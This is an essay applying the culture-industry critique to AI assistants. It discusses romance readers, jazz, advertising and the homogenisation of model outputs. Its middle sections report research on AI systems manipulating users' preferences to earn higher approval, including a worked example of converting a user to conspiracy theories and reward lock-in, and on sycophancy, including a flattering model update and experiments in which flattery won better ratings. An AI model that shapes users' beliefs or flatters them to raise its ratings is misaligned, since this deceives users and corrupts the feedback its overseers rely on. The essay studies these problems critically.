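Janice Radway supplied the most detailed evidence. In the early 1980s she studied women in an American community she called Smithton who bought romance novels on the advice of a bookseller, Dorothy Evans. According to Knowt's *Women Read the Romance*, study notes on one of Radway's articles, the research included sixty hours of interviews, conversations with sixteen regular customers and a questionnaire for forty-two women.

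Radway reported in *Reading the Romance* (1984) that the women talked about the act of reading rather than the plots, as she had expected. Reading gave them time alone in houses where everyone else made demands on them. "My body is in the room but the rest of me is not," Evans said of her own reading. Husbands objected to the expense or wanted their wives to watch television with them, and some women hid the bookshop's distinctive blue bags. Radway explained the appeal using the sociologist Nancy Chodorow's argument that families expect women to sustain everyone else emotionally but make nobody responsible for sustaining the women. According to *Confluent Love and the Evolution of Ideal Intimacy* (2022), the readers preferred stories in which the heroine makes the relationship more equal and disliked those in which men treat sex as purely physical.

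These women were not reacting automatically, since they chose between books and used them to get privacy, which no publisher had written into the story. However, the sample was small, and Matthews (2014), in *Studying the Romance Reader, Then and Now*, notes that the readers were of a similar social class and lived in the same area. Customers who rely on a devoted bookseller are probably also keener and choosier than most readers.

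Other parts of the study fit the culture industry thesis fairly well. Many of Radway's readers said they read to "escape", much as Horkheimer and Adorno's housewife had found refuge in the dark cinema forty years earlier. Publishers also advertised romances as an escape. Harlequin called its novels "the books that let you escape", and Silhouette hired the actor Ricardo Montalban to say on television that romances soothed away the day's tensions. The publishers had done extensive market research, so they may have learned the word from readers, or readers may have learned it from them, or both. The interviews cannot settle this. A review in *Radical Teacher*, *Reading the Romance* (2019), adds that romance publishing had by then adopted the "audience-creation" methods standard elsewhere in mass culture. According to a publisher's summary on FlexPub, Radway held that the novels make conventional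 roles for women seem desirable, and that readers should take their protest beyond reading and into their actual relationships.

The best reply to the active-audience objection is that interpreting a product is different from demanding it. A woman may read a romance as a protest against her marriage, but the publisher records only that she bought it, and will offer similar books next month. Readers who resist the message leave the circle of retroactive need intact as long as they keep buying. Jim McGuigan, a British sociologist, made a related criticism in 1992, which Pace reports with approval. He observed that Fiske's free and inventive audience resembles the sovereign consumer of free-market economics. If buying a product is enough to make it the buyer's own, nobody can criticise the people who decided what to sell.

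Research on television news also suggests that viewers are better able to resist a message when they have independent knowledge of its subject. The Glasgow University Media Group studied how audiences understood coverage of the British miners' strike of 1984–85. Viewers largely agreed about what the message was, but those who had been on a picket line were more likely to doubt that violence by strikers was typical, because they knew something about the strike that they had not learned from the news.

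The objection therefore refutes the weakest part of the thesis, the claim that the industry does its customers' thinking for them. It is much less effective against the claim about how demand arises, and people with little independent experience of a subject may not resist much.

### Elitism and jazz

Many readers have found the whole argument snobbish, and Adorno's remarks on jazz are their best evidence. He attacked jazz in a 1936 essay and kept returning to it. The 1944 chapter describes a jazz musician who cannot play a simple Beethoven minuet without syncopating it, and who smiles superciliously when asked to keep to the beat. New World Encyclopedia's *Theodor Adorno* points out that people often used "jazz" at the time for popular music in general, and many of Adorno's examples do come from commercial dance bands. That excuses part of what he wrote, but not his confidence that improvisers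 had quickly used up the possibilities of their harmonic framework. While he and Horkheimer were writing in Los Angeles, musicians in Harlem were developing bebop, much of it on the chords of existing popular songs.

Adorno's musical test was also unfair. He judged a detail by whether it changes the whole piece, as Beethoven's details do. A jazz solo can leave the form unchanged and still be worth hearing for its timing, its tone, or how the player responds to the rest of the band. Urbanomic's *Dialectic of Pop* defends pop against Adorno on similar grounds, treating it as an artistic form with its own way of making music from sounds.

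Horkheimer and Adorno's explanation of exceptions weakens their case. They wrote that Hollywood forgave the film director Orson Welles for breaking its rules because his departures served to confirm the system. If both conformity and departure count as evidence for their thesis, no film could count against it.

Horkheimer and Adorno had a better defence against the charge of snobbery than their tone suggests. They said that light entertainment was not a decayed form of art, and that serious art had depended on excluding the lower classes. Adorno wrote in 1941 that only people whose lives put less strain on them could give music their full concentration, so he blamed working conditions rather than the listeners. In the preface to *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, they distinguished themselves from critics such as Aldous Huxley, who wanted to defend culture as a value. Yet they also wrote, though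 their theory did not require it, that the people most disappointed by the closing of cinemas would be "the slow-witted".

Without the contempt, the term "standardization" describes many songs and films rather than criticizing them. The argument about retroactive need is unaffected, because it never depended on the products being bad. Suppose an opera house has staged the same twelve works for forty years, for subscribers who have heard hardly any others. If its director cites the full seats as the reason to stage them again, he is relying on a demand that his own programme helped produce, however good the operas are.

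## How an assistant can shape the approval it is trained on

An opera house can create the taste that fills its seats by staging the same works for decades. An assistant could do something similar much faster, but only if training rewards it for answers that people approve of and using it changes what they approve of. If using it didn't change users' taste, the assistant would only follow that taste. It might still change people if training didn't reward approval, but nothing would steer the change towards whatever earns better ratings.

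Human feedback training meets the first condition. Whether using an assistant changes what people approve of is an empirical question. If it does, retroactive need has a mechanism that researchers can examine step by step. Horkheimer and Adorno never had such a mechanism for the cinema.

### A user whose preferences can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, worked out mathematically how the two conditions could combine. They started from the Markov decision process, a standard description of a system that chooses actions one after another. It has four parts:

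- a set of states, which are the situations the system can face;
- a set of actions;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state after an action;
- a reward function, which gives every step a score.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Training is meant to find the policy with the highest expected total score over a certain number of steps, called the horizon.

In this description the reward function never changes, so if it represents a user's preferences, the user goes on liking the same things whatever the system does. Carroll and colleagues therefore added the user's cognitive state, written θ (theta), which includes anything in the person that affects how they evaluate the system's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. An action can now change θ as well as the outside situation. Each θ has its own reward function, so the same action can score well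 with a person in one state of mind and badly in another.

Somebody therefore has to decide which version of the person does the scoring, a question the standard description leaves out. One option is to score each action by the preferences the person has at the time. Another is to score every action by the preferences the person had at the start.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a system chooses at each step whether to expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Exposure turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and if the system does nothing, he returns to his natural state. In that state he hates the idea of seeing such material and scores an exposure at −100, but as a conspiracy theorist he scores it at +100.

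The paper's appendix gives the scores for doing nothing, using a story about a fitness coach that has the same mathematical structure. One structure can fit both good and bad influence, which is itself a difficulty.

| | The system exposes Bob | The system does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob in his natural state** | −100 | +10 |
| **Bob as a conspiracy theorist** | +100 | −100 |

Suppose that training adds up Bob's approval as he gives it, and that he starts in his natural state. The first exposure lowers the total by 100 points, because Bob is still in his natural state when he scores it. Each later exposure raises the total by 100, because Bob has by then become a conspiracy theorist.

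| Number of steps | Total for exposing Bob every time | Total for doing nothing every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Over H steps, constant exposure earns 100 × (H − 2) and doing nothing earns 10 × H, so exposure earns more once H is at least 3. Switching between the two never beats the better of them, so the best policy over three or more steps is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one. He ends up sincerely satisfied, and anyone who looked only at his ratings from the second step onwards would see a perfect record.

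Carroll and colleagues also proved a more general result for a person with two possible cognitive states, where an influencing action moves the person permanently from one to the other. If the system can earn a higher average score after the move than the best average it can earn without it, influence becomes optimal once the horizon is long enough, because any initial loss, however large, matters less as the number of later steps grows.

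Scores can even rise when the person never wants the influence. In another of the paper's examples, someone in the first state gives 5 points when the system does nothing and 0 when it influences them. In the second state they give 25 and 20, so in both states they would rather the system did nothing. Influence moves the person into the second state or keeps them there. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 15 points, while influencing the person twice and then doing nothing earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because the person scores both actions more generously in the second state.

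Someone who trusts present approval could accept the result in Bob's case. If his scores measure how well his life is going, the conspiracy theories leave him better off. Carroll and colleagues answer that adding the scores treats a point from one Bob as equal to a point from the other, and nothing in the ratings guarantees this. Letting natural Bob lower his score until it outweighed all the later ones would not help, because the other Bob could raise his in response, and the two could keep adjusting their scores without end.

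### Scoring by the preferences Bob started with

An obvious remedy is to score everything by Bob's initial preferences. This works if he starts in his natural state. Three exposures then total −300 and doing nothing totals 30, so the best policy is to leave him alone.

But suppose Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the company learned his preferences. Three exposures then earn 300 points, and doing nothing loses 300. If he loses interest by chance, perhaps after a long talk with his sister, his new dislike of the material does not change the scoring, and the highest-scoring policy is to draw him back in. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob about his preferences again from time to time may not help, because while he is locked in he will sincerely ask for more conspiracy material.

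The paper gives a more ordinary case, in which a man called Charlie uses a therapy chatbot. If the company learns his preferences while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns after he would have begun to question them.

People's initial preferences can also be for things they would hate once they had them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life if he became one. Scoring by his initial ambition favours an assistant that persuades him to become a poet and keeps him one, even though he would then score each step at −10.

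If advertisers have already shaped the preferences that people bring to an assistant, as Marcuse would have expected, training the assistant on those preferences will preserve the advertisers' influence. Training on people's present approval can also shape their preferences in new ways.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding whose scores count. Each either rewarded some undesirable influence or was so cautious that it often ruled out everything except doing nothing. The most cautious one allows a policy only if the person would prefer its results to those of inaction in every cognitive state they could reach, and in Bob's case only inaction meets that test.

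### How far ahead training looks

The system needs three steps to benefit from changing Bob, but ordinary human feedback training often scores one answer at a time. When it does, an answer that makes a user easier to please next month gets no credit for that month's ratings, which seriously limits the mechanism.

It doesn't remove the problem, though, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have changed them. If one exposure turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, he gives it +100, while an unchanged Bob gives only +10 for being left alone, so influencing him scores higher even over a single step. Carroll and colleagues argue that standard human feedback training resembles this way of scoring, since people compare finished answers. They suggest that this is one way to understand why models flatter raters, sound more authoritative than they should, or hide information,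 all of which can win a rater over before the rating.

The rater is often not the user. A company may pay people to compare answers, and someone who spends a minute on an answer written for Ana does not talk to the app every night for a year as she does. If Ana slowly changes, that affects later training only if the company also trains on its users' behavior, such as their thumbs-up ratings.

Companies can also give a system a longer horizon without meaning to. Carroll and colleagues considered a recommender system that picks each item by its predicted effect on a long-term measure, such as how long a person keeps watching. If the company keeps retraining the predictions on the results, under idealised conditions the system ends up with the same policy as one that plans ahead. A company that kept whichever version of its assistant brought more people back would apply a similar pressure, even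 if no training run optimised for anything beyond a single answer. American songwriters likewise arrived at the thirty-two-bar chorus without planning it, by copying what had sold.

Optimizing for longer-term results can also reduce bad influence. Clickbait earns clicks today but makes people distrust the recommendations later, so a longer horizon can discourage it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

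### What ratings reward

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that gave users' ratings more influence over GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Users soon complained that the assistant praised almost anything they wrote, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

In its account of the episode, published in early May, OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The small number of users who tried the new version before its release had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

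The episode is good evidence that rewarding approval can produce flattery, although OpenAI was explaining a failure after the fact and blamed a combination of changes. It doesn't show that flattery changed what users wanted. Many users disliked the flattery, and OpenAI responded to their complaints within days. People may well enjoy one flattering answer and still object to an assistant that flatters them all the time, and a thumbs-up on that answer records only that they enjoyed it.

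Experiments can separate flattery from everything else that affects a rating. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first compared eleven models with people and found that, on average, the models endorsed what a user had done or was considering 49 per cent more often. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51 per cent of cases.

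They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own in an eight-turn chat. Some talked to a model that affirmed their actions, and the rest to one that did not. Those who talked to the affirming model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

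Participants still preferred the sycophantic model. Across the experiments, they rated its answers 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, and in the live chat they rated their likelihood of returning 13 per cent higher. Many called the sycophantic model "objective" or "fair". In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75 per cent of participants who had received the franker advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received sycophantic advice.

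One of the experiments also varied whether participants believed that an AI had written the reply. Those who believed this trusted the reply less and thought it was worse, but its flattery affected their judgement just as much.

Cheng and colleagues compared affirmation with disapproval and had no neutral version, partly because people tended to read neutral answers as agreement. The experiments therefore can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. The researchers also measured what people intended to do, not whether they later apologised. Still, it is fairly clear that the answers that made people less willing to make up with someone also got better ratings, which is the result that matters most for training.

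Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in ordinary use of Claude, where risky conversations got more thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. Severe cases were rare. The researchers found severe potential to distort a user's beliefs about reality in 0.076 per cent of conversations, but at that rate a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. When they also counted moderate cases and the other kinds of risk, the rate was below 1 per cent for conversations about software development but about 8 per cent for those about relationships and lifestyle.

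The approval ratings come from a separate dataset of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Users chose whether to rate these conversations, and those who did may not be typical.

The ratings also varied with whether users seemed to have noticed that something was wrong. Conversations with signs that the user had actually adopted a false belief still got more approval than the baseline. Those with signs that the user had acted against their own values got much less, probably because those signs included expressions of regret. Approval ratings can therefore help detect harm that users see, but not harm that consists in failing to see something, which is the kind that worried Marcuse most.

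These findings are correlations. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a franker assistant. Someone who arrives looking for confirmation may be quick to give a thumbs-up whatever the assistant does, and Sharma and colleagues found that most users whose beliefs were at risk actively sought validation. The share of risky conversations in the feedback data rose over the year, but the researchers could not tell whether the models, the users, or changes in who gave feedback caused the rise.

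They also tested a preference model directly, using 360 invented prompts that encouraged an assistant to take over the user's judgement. They generated 32 answers to each prompt and had the model choose the best from larger and larger samples. If it favoured answers that took over the user's judgement, the share of such answers among its choices should have risen as the samples grew, but it hardly changed. The model's makers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it was evidently a better guide than raw thumbs-up ratings, though choosing by it didn't make the bad answers rarer.

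Written principles also shape an assistant alongside feedback, and companies can test for flattery before a release. How much approval affects a particular assistant depends on how its maker weighs these signals, which outsiders rarely know.

### What use does to people's judgement

Several experiments have tested whether an assistant can change its users' opinions, and the most direct ones concern writing. The newest, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026 and reports two experiments with 2,582 people, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University. Participants wrote about a social issue while an assistant suggested sentence completions that favoured one side. In a survey afterwards, the attitudes of people who had used the assistant had moved towards its position. The topics included the death penalty,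 standardised testing in schools and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

The researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others about it afterwards. Neither measure reduced the shift, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*. This surprised Williams-Ceci, because similar measures had protected people against misinformation in earlier research.

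*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how such shifts could happen. People who wrote with an opinionated assistant searched their own memories less for ideas and instead judged and elaborated on the assistant's suggestions. This supports a modest version of Horkheimer and Adorno's claim that industry does its customers' schematising for them. The writers still made judgements, but the assistant had supplied much of what they were judging. Ben does even less than these writers, since he only presses send.

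An earlier experiment found the same effect with a different topic. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that the researchers had configured to argue for one side. The assistant's slant affected both the opinions in the posts, as assessed by 500 independent judges, and the attitudes participants reported in a survey. Maurice Jakesch and Mor Naaman worked on both this study and the one from 2026, so the later study is not an independent replication, but it extends the result to several political questions.

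The effect also occurs outside writing and politics. Glickman and Sharot (2025), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed people groups of twelve faces and asked whether each group looked more sad or more happy. In each of 300 rounds, participants gave an answer, saw a biased algorithm's answer and could then change their own. They changed it in about 33 per cent of rounds when the algorithm's answer differed from theirs, and in 0.3 per cent when it matched. Working with the algorithm made people's own judgements more biased.

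These experiments show that an AI can change people's opinions and judgements, but they didn't measure whether people's standards for a good answer changed as well. It is reasonable to infer that they did, since somebody whom an assistant has nudged towards supporting the death penalty will presumably think more highly of an answer that defends it.

In the writing experiments, researchers also biased the assistants on purpose and surveyed participants right after the task. Apart from a month-long trial of relationship-seeking AI, little of this evidence shows whether such changes last long enough to affect the ratings that train the next model.

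A company could test whether an assistant changes the approval it is trained on. It could give a random half of its volunteers a more agreeable assistant for six months, then ask everyone to rate the same answers without knowing which model wrote them. If the people who had used the agreeable version preferred agreeable answers more than the others did, using it would have changed what they approve of. If the company then trained its next model on their ratings, the changed preferences would shape that model too.

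Until someone publishes a test like that, retroactive need remains a plausible account of assistants. There is evidence for each step, but nobody has shown the steps working together. This evidence is still stronger than Adorno's proverb about drops and stones, because in the experiments on advice and on writing, researchers assigned people to different assistants and compared the results.

### Influence without a plan

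An assistant can shape the approval it is trained on without anyone intending it. Carroll and colleagues say that a way of scoring a system creates an incentive for influence if every best policy under it changes how the person's preferences develop, compared with how they would have developed if the system had done nothing. The definition deliberately includes side effects. Their extreme example is a scoring rule that rewards only randomness. The best policy then ignores the user, but its random actions may still change the user's preferences.

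Bob's programmers may only have wanted to please him. The system can convert him without containing anything like a plan to do so, because training keeps whatever scores well. Carroll and colleagues point out that the problem would exist even if companies cared only about their users' welfare, and that commercial pressure adds to the concern.

Marcuse's definition does not require intent either, because a company's interest in a need depends on what the company gains from it, whatever its staff intend. His word "impose" does suggest a deliberate act, and the carmaker that restyles its cars every autumn is acting deliberately. But Marcuse was describing how a whole society organises work and consumption, and most of the people who keep such a society going do not intend to impose needs on anyone.

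His definition does require that someone's interest lie behind the need. Suppose training accidentally makes an assistant hard to stop using, and its maker notices the extra use, profits from it and leaves the model unchanged. The maker's interest then helps explain why the need persists, even though nobody designed it. If heavy users on a flat subscription cost the maker more than they pay, this explanation fails, and the need may be an accident that serves no one's interest.

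A need that an assistant has created fits the rest of the definition only if it also does harm. Bob's appetite for conspiracy theories could easily qualify if it makes him hostile to his neighbours. Even if an assistant had taught its users to prefer answers in short paragraphs, that preference would not qualify.

Through this mechanism, Ana's app could have created the need it meets without anybody trying to make it hard to give up. The company's design documents might then show no such intent. It would be more useful to know whether the company trained the app on ratings from users like her, and whether those users came back more often after each update.

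## How far assistants fit the culture industry description

Training on human feedback is a possible mechanism for retroactive need, but Horkheimer and Adorno made other claims about the culture industry. They argued that its products were all alike and that their variety only served to sort customers. They also argued that it did people's thinking for them, let nobody answer back and had merged with advertising. Assistants could fit some of these claims and not others.

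### How alike the assistants are

Adorno and Horkheimer began their chapter by writing that culture "now impresses the same stamp on everything". In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) looked for similar uniformity in the answers of more than 70 language models. They took 100 real chatbot requests with no single right answer and had each model answer each request 50 times. They then used software to score how close any two answers were in meaning. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and a score near 0 means the answers have almost nothing in common.

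When a model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity score above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Different models' answers were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and one from OpenAI both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". This opening is a standard part in Adorno's sense, since the two models' versions could be swapped without anyone noticing.

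*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that the original study made the similarity look larger than it is. That study compared its results only with pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which score about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to the same request will score higher because they share a subject. A fairer comparison uses answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as one metaphor of time as a river and another of time as a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues found that such pairs typically score about 0.7, and between 20 and 32 per cent score above 0.8. In the original study, 61 per cent of pairs scored above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. Some extra similarity therefore remains, but much less than the first comparison suggested.

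Neither study measured how alike people's answers would be. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors about time, four out of five answers included a river. But people have compared time to a river since the ancient Greeks, and they might do it just as often as the models. To find out, the researchers paid people online to answer three of the prompts, but they did not use the submissions as a comparison because they suspected that chatbots had written most of them.

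*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) reports that, in a study of 2,200 college admissions essays, each additional essay by a person added more new ideas than each additional one by GPT-4, an OpenAI model. This held even when the researchers changed the model's prompts and settings to encourage variety.

Users can still ask for something less obvious, which a cinema audience in 1944 could not do, and asking has some effect. When Schaeffer and colleagues told their models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48 to about 35 per cent. The number of different ideas didn't clearly rise, however, so the models may have spread their answers more evenly over much the same ideas.

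### Users' own writing and speech

Similar answers matter more if they make users' own work similar. The meta-analysis *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) pooled six experiments with 1,017 participants that compared people working with AI to people working alone. The ideas of people working with AI were 0.86 standard deviations less varied. That is a large difference, but it comes from only six experiments.

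*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* also describes an experiment that suggests how this happens. People who used ChatGPT each came up with more ideas, but the group's ideas were more alike because the model had suggested similar things to different people. Each person saw a longer list than they would have written alone and had good reason to be pleased with it. Only someone who read all the lists together could see how much they overlapped, so even honest user ratings will miss this kind of loss.

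The loss also depends on what people are trying to do. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) reports two randomised trials, one with 200 people writing short stories and one with 400 people writing pitches for a digital camera. Half could use an assistant however they liked. The researchers also promised half of the participants a bonus for originality and the rest a bonus for technical quality.

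The drafts that the assistant wrote in full were strikingly similar, and the stories often began with "I woke up". But participants seldom submitted a draft unchanged. Their edits restored much of the variety found in texts that people wrote alone, though by most measures not all of it. Among people with an assistant, those rewarded for originality wrote more varied pitches and copied less of its text. The stories showed the same tendency, but it was too weak to rule out chance. Participants with more experience of AI relied on its suggestions more and produced more similar work, so practice alone may not solve the problem.

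Speech is a stricter test of influence than writing, because people can't paste a chatbot's words into a live conversation. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) analyses unscripted speech from more than 800,000 podcast episodes. It compares the use of words that ChatGPT favours with a forecast based on other words whose use had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release. A year to eighteen months after the release, the share of science and technology podcast episodes containing "delve" was about 44 per cent above the forecast.

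The researchers also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture game with a chatbot instructed to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. People pick up words from one another in much the same way, but a chatbot is unusual in how many people talk to it.

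News writing has changed too. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, identified the 20 words in each language that an OpenAI model overused most when it continued news sentences. Between 2020–21 and 2023–24, the use of these words in the news rose by 15.1 per cent on average, although it fell in eight of the languages. The use of a comparison set of words fell by 4.5 per cent. Some journalists may have published text that a model wrote, so the rise doesn't show how far their own vocabulary changed.

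"Delve" later fell below its forecast, although words such as "boast" and "meticulous" stayed above theirs. The decline began around the time a newer model became free and people began to recognise "delve" as a sign of AI writing. If that recognition caused part of the decline, speakers were doing more than absorbing what they heard. They could drop a habit once they knew its source, at least when it was as easy to spot as a single word.

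### Personal fit or pseudo-individualization

The film studios sorted their customers into a few types. An assistant can instead use what one person has told it over months of conversation, which looks like the opposite of a standard product. This personalization could still be pseudo-individualization if the assistant just adds the user's name and favourite tone to advice it would give anybody.

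In practical matters, assistants often do fit their answers to the individual. Chen's assistant explains the specific letter his landlord sent, and leaving nuts out of a recipe matters to someone with a potentially fatal allergy. Fitting answers to a person's taste is harder. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each of a large set of answers and found that automated judges, including the models that companies use to score answers in training, matched human ratings less well where people's preferences differed. A company that trains on such scores will find it easier to reward what most people like than what only one person likes. Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025), in *The Intercepted Self*, similarly argue that AI-generated texts tend towards an average that seldom reflects the person who asked for them.

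An experiment could distinguish real fit from the appearance of it. Suppose that a thousand long-term users ask their assistant to recommend a novel, and that success means finishing the book. The assistant bases each recommendation on one of three histories, chosen at random:

- the user's own history;
- that of a stranger of the same age, sex and income;
- that of a stranger chosen at random.

The researchers tell half of the users in each group that the assistant chose the book especially for them, and tell the other half nothing.

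If people finish more books when the assistant chooses them using their own history than when it uses a similar stranger's, the assistant fits its choices to the person. If both histories work equally well, and better than a random stranger's, it fits its choices only to a type, as the studios did. If it makes no difference whose history the assistant uses, but people rate a book higher when they believe the assistant chose it for them, the personalization is pseudo-individual.

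This experiment would not show where anyone's taste came from, because an assistant that had gradually narrowed a reader's interests to thrillers would do very well at recommending thrillers to that reader.

### Doing the user's thinking

OpenAI wrote in its announcement about advertising that ChatGPT can help people "frame the decision, establish criteria" and understand the alternatives. This is close to what Horkheimer and Adorno meant by doing the customer's schematising. Someone who has never bought a boiler doesn't know what makes one good, so the assistant supplies the criteria as well as a list of boilers that meet them. An honest plumber does the same, and nobody thinks customers should work out the criteria for boilers alone. Supplying the criteria matters more when someone is deciding whether to leave her husband, because choosing them is then most of the decision.

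Schiller and colleagues describe a further step, in which a system anticipates what users are about to do and does it first. They call this interception and trace it through what people produce, the circumstances in which they act, and their relation to themselves. A person who wants to know when to leave for a meeting would once have checked a calendar, searched their email for the address and looked at a map. Apple has promised that Siri will give the answer directly. This saves attention but removes some chances to reconsider, since someone who opens the calendar may notice that the meeting clashes with their daughter's concert.

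Schiller and colleagues discuss a definition on which an AI assistant acts as its user expects and avoids surprising them. They point out that a human secretary has their own point of view. A secretary who thinks a trip is pointless may say so. An assistant that did only what its user would expect could prolong habits the user might otherwise have dropped, as with Charlie and his therapy chatbot. *The Intercepted Self* is a philosophical argument and does not measure how often any of this happens.

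Jo and Raghavan's trials give some evidence against the idea that users simply hand over their thinking. In the story trial, 91 per cent of the people with an assistant asked it for at least one complete draft, but most then revised what they got. Editing requests were more common than requests for drafts. However, these people could earn bonuses and had to submit something, whereas Ben has no such incentive when he sends a birthday greeting. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) notes that most research has studied people who remain responsible for the writing while AI makes suggestions, which is the reverse of Ben's arrangement.

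Adorno saw a better possibility for computers. In a 1964 radio talk quoted in *Maschinendämmerung* (Hayner, 2025), he said that their humane purpose would be to relieve people's thinking, freeing it for knowledge that its starting points did not already contain. By that standard, it matters what people do with the thinking they save. The assistant has freed Ben for something better than drafting if he spends the time visiting the friend whose father died, but not if he spends it sending three times as many messages that he hasn't written.

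### Telephone or radio

Adorno and Horkheimer contrasted the telephone with the radio. The telephone "still allowed the subscriber to play the role of subject", someone who speaks for himself and can start a conversation. The radio turned everyone into a listener and sent them all the same programmes. They called the telephone liberal and the radio democratic, the latter ironically, because its listeners were equal only in having no say. "No machinery of rejoinder has been devised," they wrote. Private broadcasters had no freedom either, except as supervised amateurs.

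In most respects a conversation with an assistant resembles a telephone call. Ana decides when to talk and what to talk about. She can interrupt, ask for reasons or complain that the advice is useless, and what she says affects the next answer. People who dislike the big companies' assistants also have more freedom than the amateur broadcasters did. Anyone with the right equipment can download and alter an open-weight model, and Schaeffer and colleagues worked with answers from 43 of them.

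But unlike a telephone company, an assistant's maker supplies the replies as well as the connection. A thousand people who ask ChatGPT for advice consult much the same model, whereas if they phoned their sisters they would hear a thousand different people. Yakura and colleagues describe language models as collapsing many voices into one, which a few providers then deliver through parallel one-to-one conversations. This makes assistants a form of broadcasting, even though each conversation is private.

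The form affects what users can notice. Radio listeners knew that their neighbours had heard the same programme, and they could discuss it the next day. Ana cannot see what the app tells other lonely people. If it gives thousands of them the same advice in slightly different words, each may think the advice is a response to her own life.

Ana's replies change her conversation, but they do not directly change how the model treats people in general. To influence that, she has to give the company feedback. Companies do collect thumbs-up ratings, and OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days when users complained. But radio stations also received letters from listeners, and in both cases the company decides how much weight to give the feedback. The claim that nobody can answer back is therefore false of conversations with an assistant, but still largely true of decisions about the model.

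### Who pays for the answers

Horkheimer and Adorno thought that the culture industry's products had merged with advertising. ChatGPT carried no advertising for the first years after its release. OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States on 9 February 2026, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Adults see them on the free version and on Go, a cheap subscription. More expensive subscriptions don't have any, and people on the free version can turn them off in exchange for fewer messages a day.

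OpenAI's advertising business grew quickly. The company's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, from October, reports more than 100,000 advertisers and ads in 89 countries. In December its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said advertising sales had reached an annual rate of $3 billion (EconoTimes, *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate*, 2026). The rate had been $2 billion before the holiday season, and the higher figure followed a spike on Cyber Monday, a day of heavy online shopping. OpenAI also earns money from subscriptions, business contracts and developers who pay for each use of its models.

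OpenAI says it labels advertisements, keeps them separate from answers and does not let them influence what ChatGPT writes. Advertisers cannot see conversations, but OpenAI uses them to choose advertisements, matching the advertisements to the topic and, depending on the user's settings, to past chats. Its rules for the first test kept advertisements away from health, mental health and politics. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explains that the system that selects advertisements runs separately from the one that writes answers, although the selection system includes a language model that interprets the chat and nominates candidates. The Next Web's *OpenAI is bringing ChatGPT ads to 31 European countries* notes that the company's privacy claims are stated principles that no one has audited.

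If the separation works as OpenAI says, ChatGPT fits this part of the thesis worse than the magazines of 1944 did. But an advertisement can be effective without changing the answer beside it, because it reaches people while they are still deciding what they want and appears next to advice they trust. OpenAI also plans to explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users, and advertisers generally use "native" for advertising that blends in with its surroundings.

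One reason to care about the separation is that warnings did not protect people in the experiments on biased writing assistants. Those experiments concerned political and social questions, so it is only an inference that a sponsor's bias would work the same way. If it did, a label saying a company had paid for part of an answer might protect users less than they expect.

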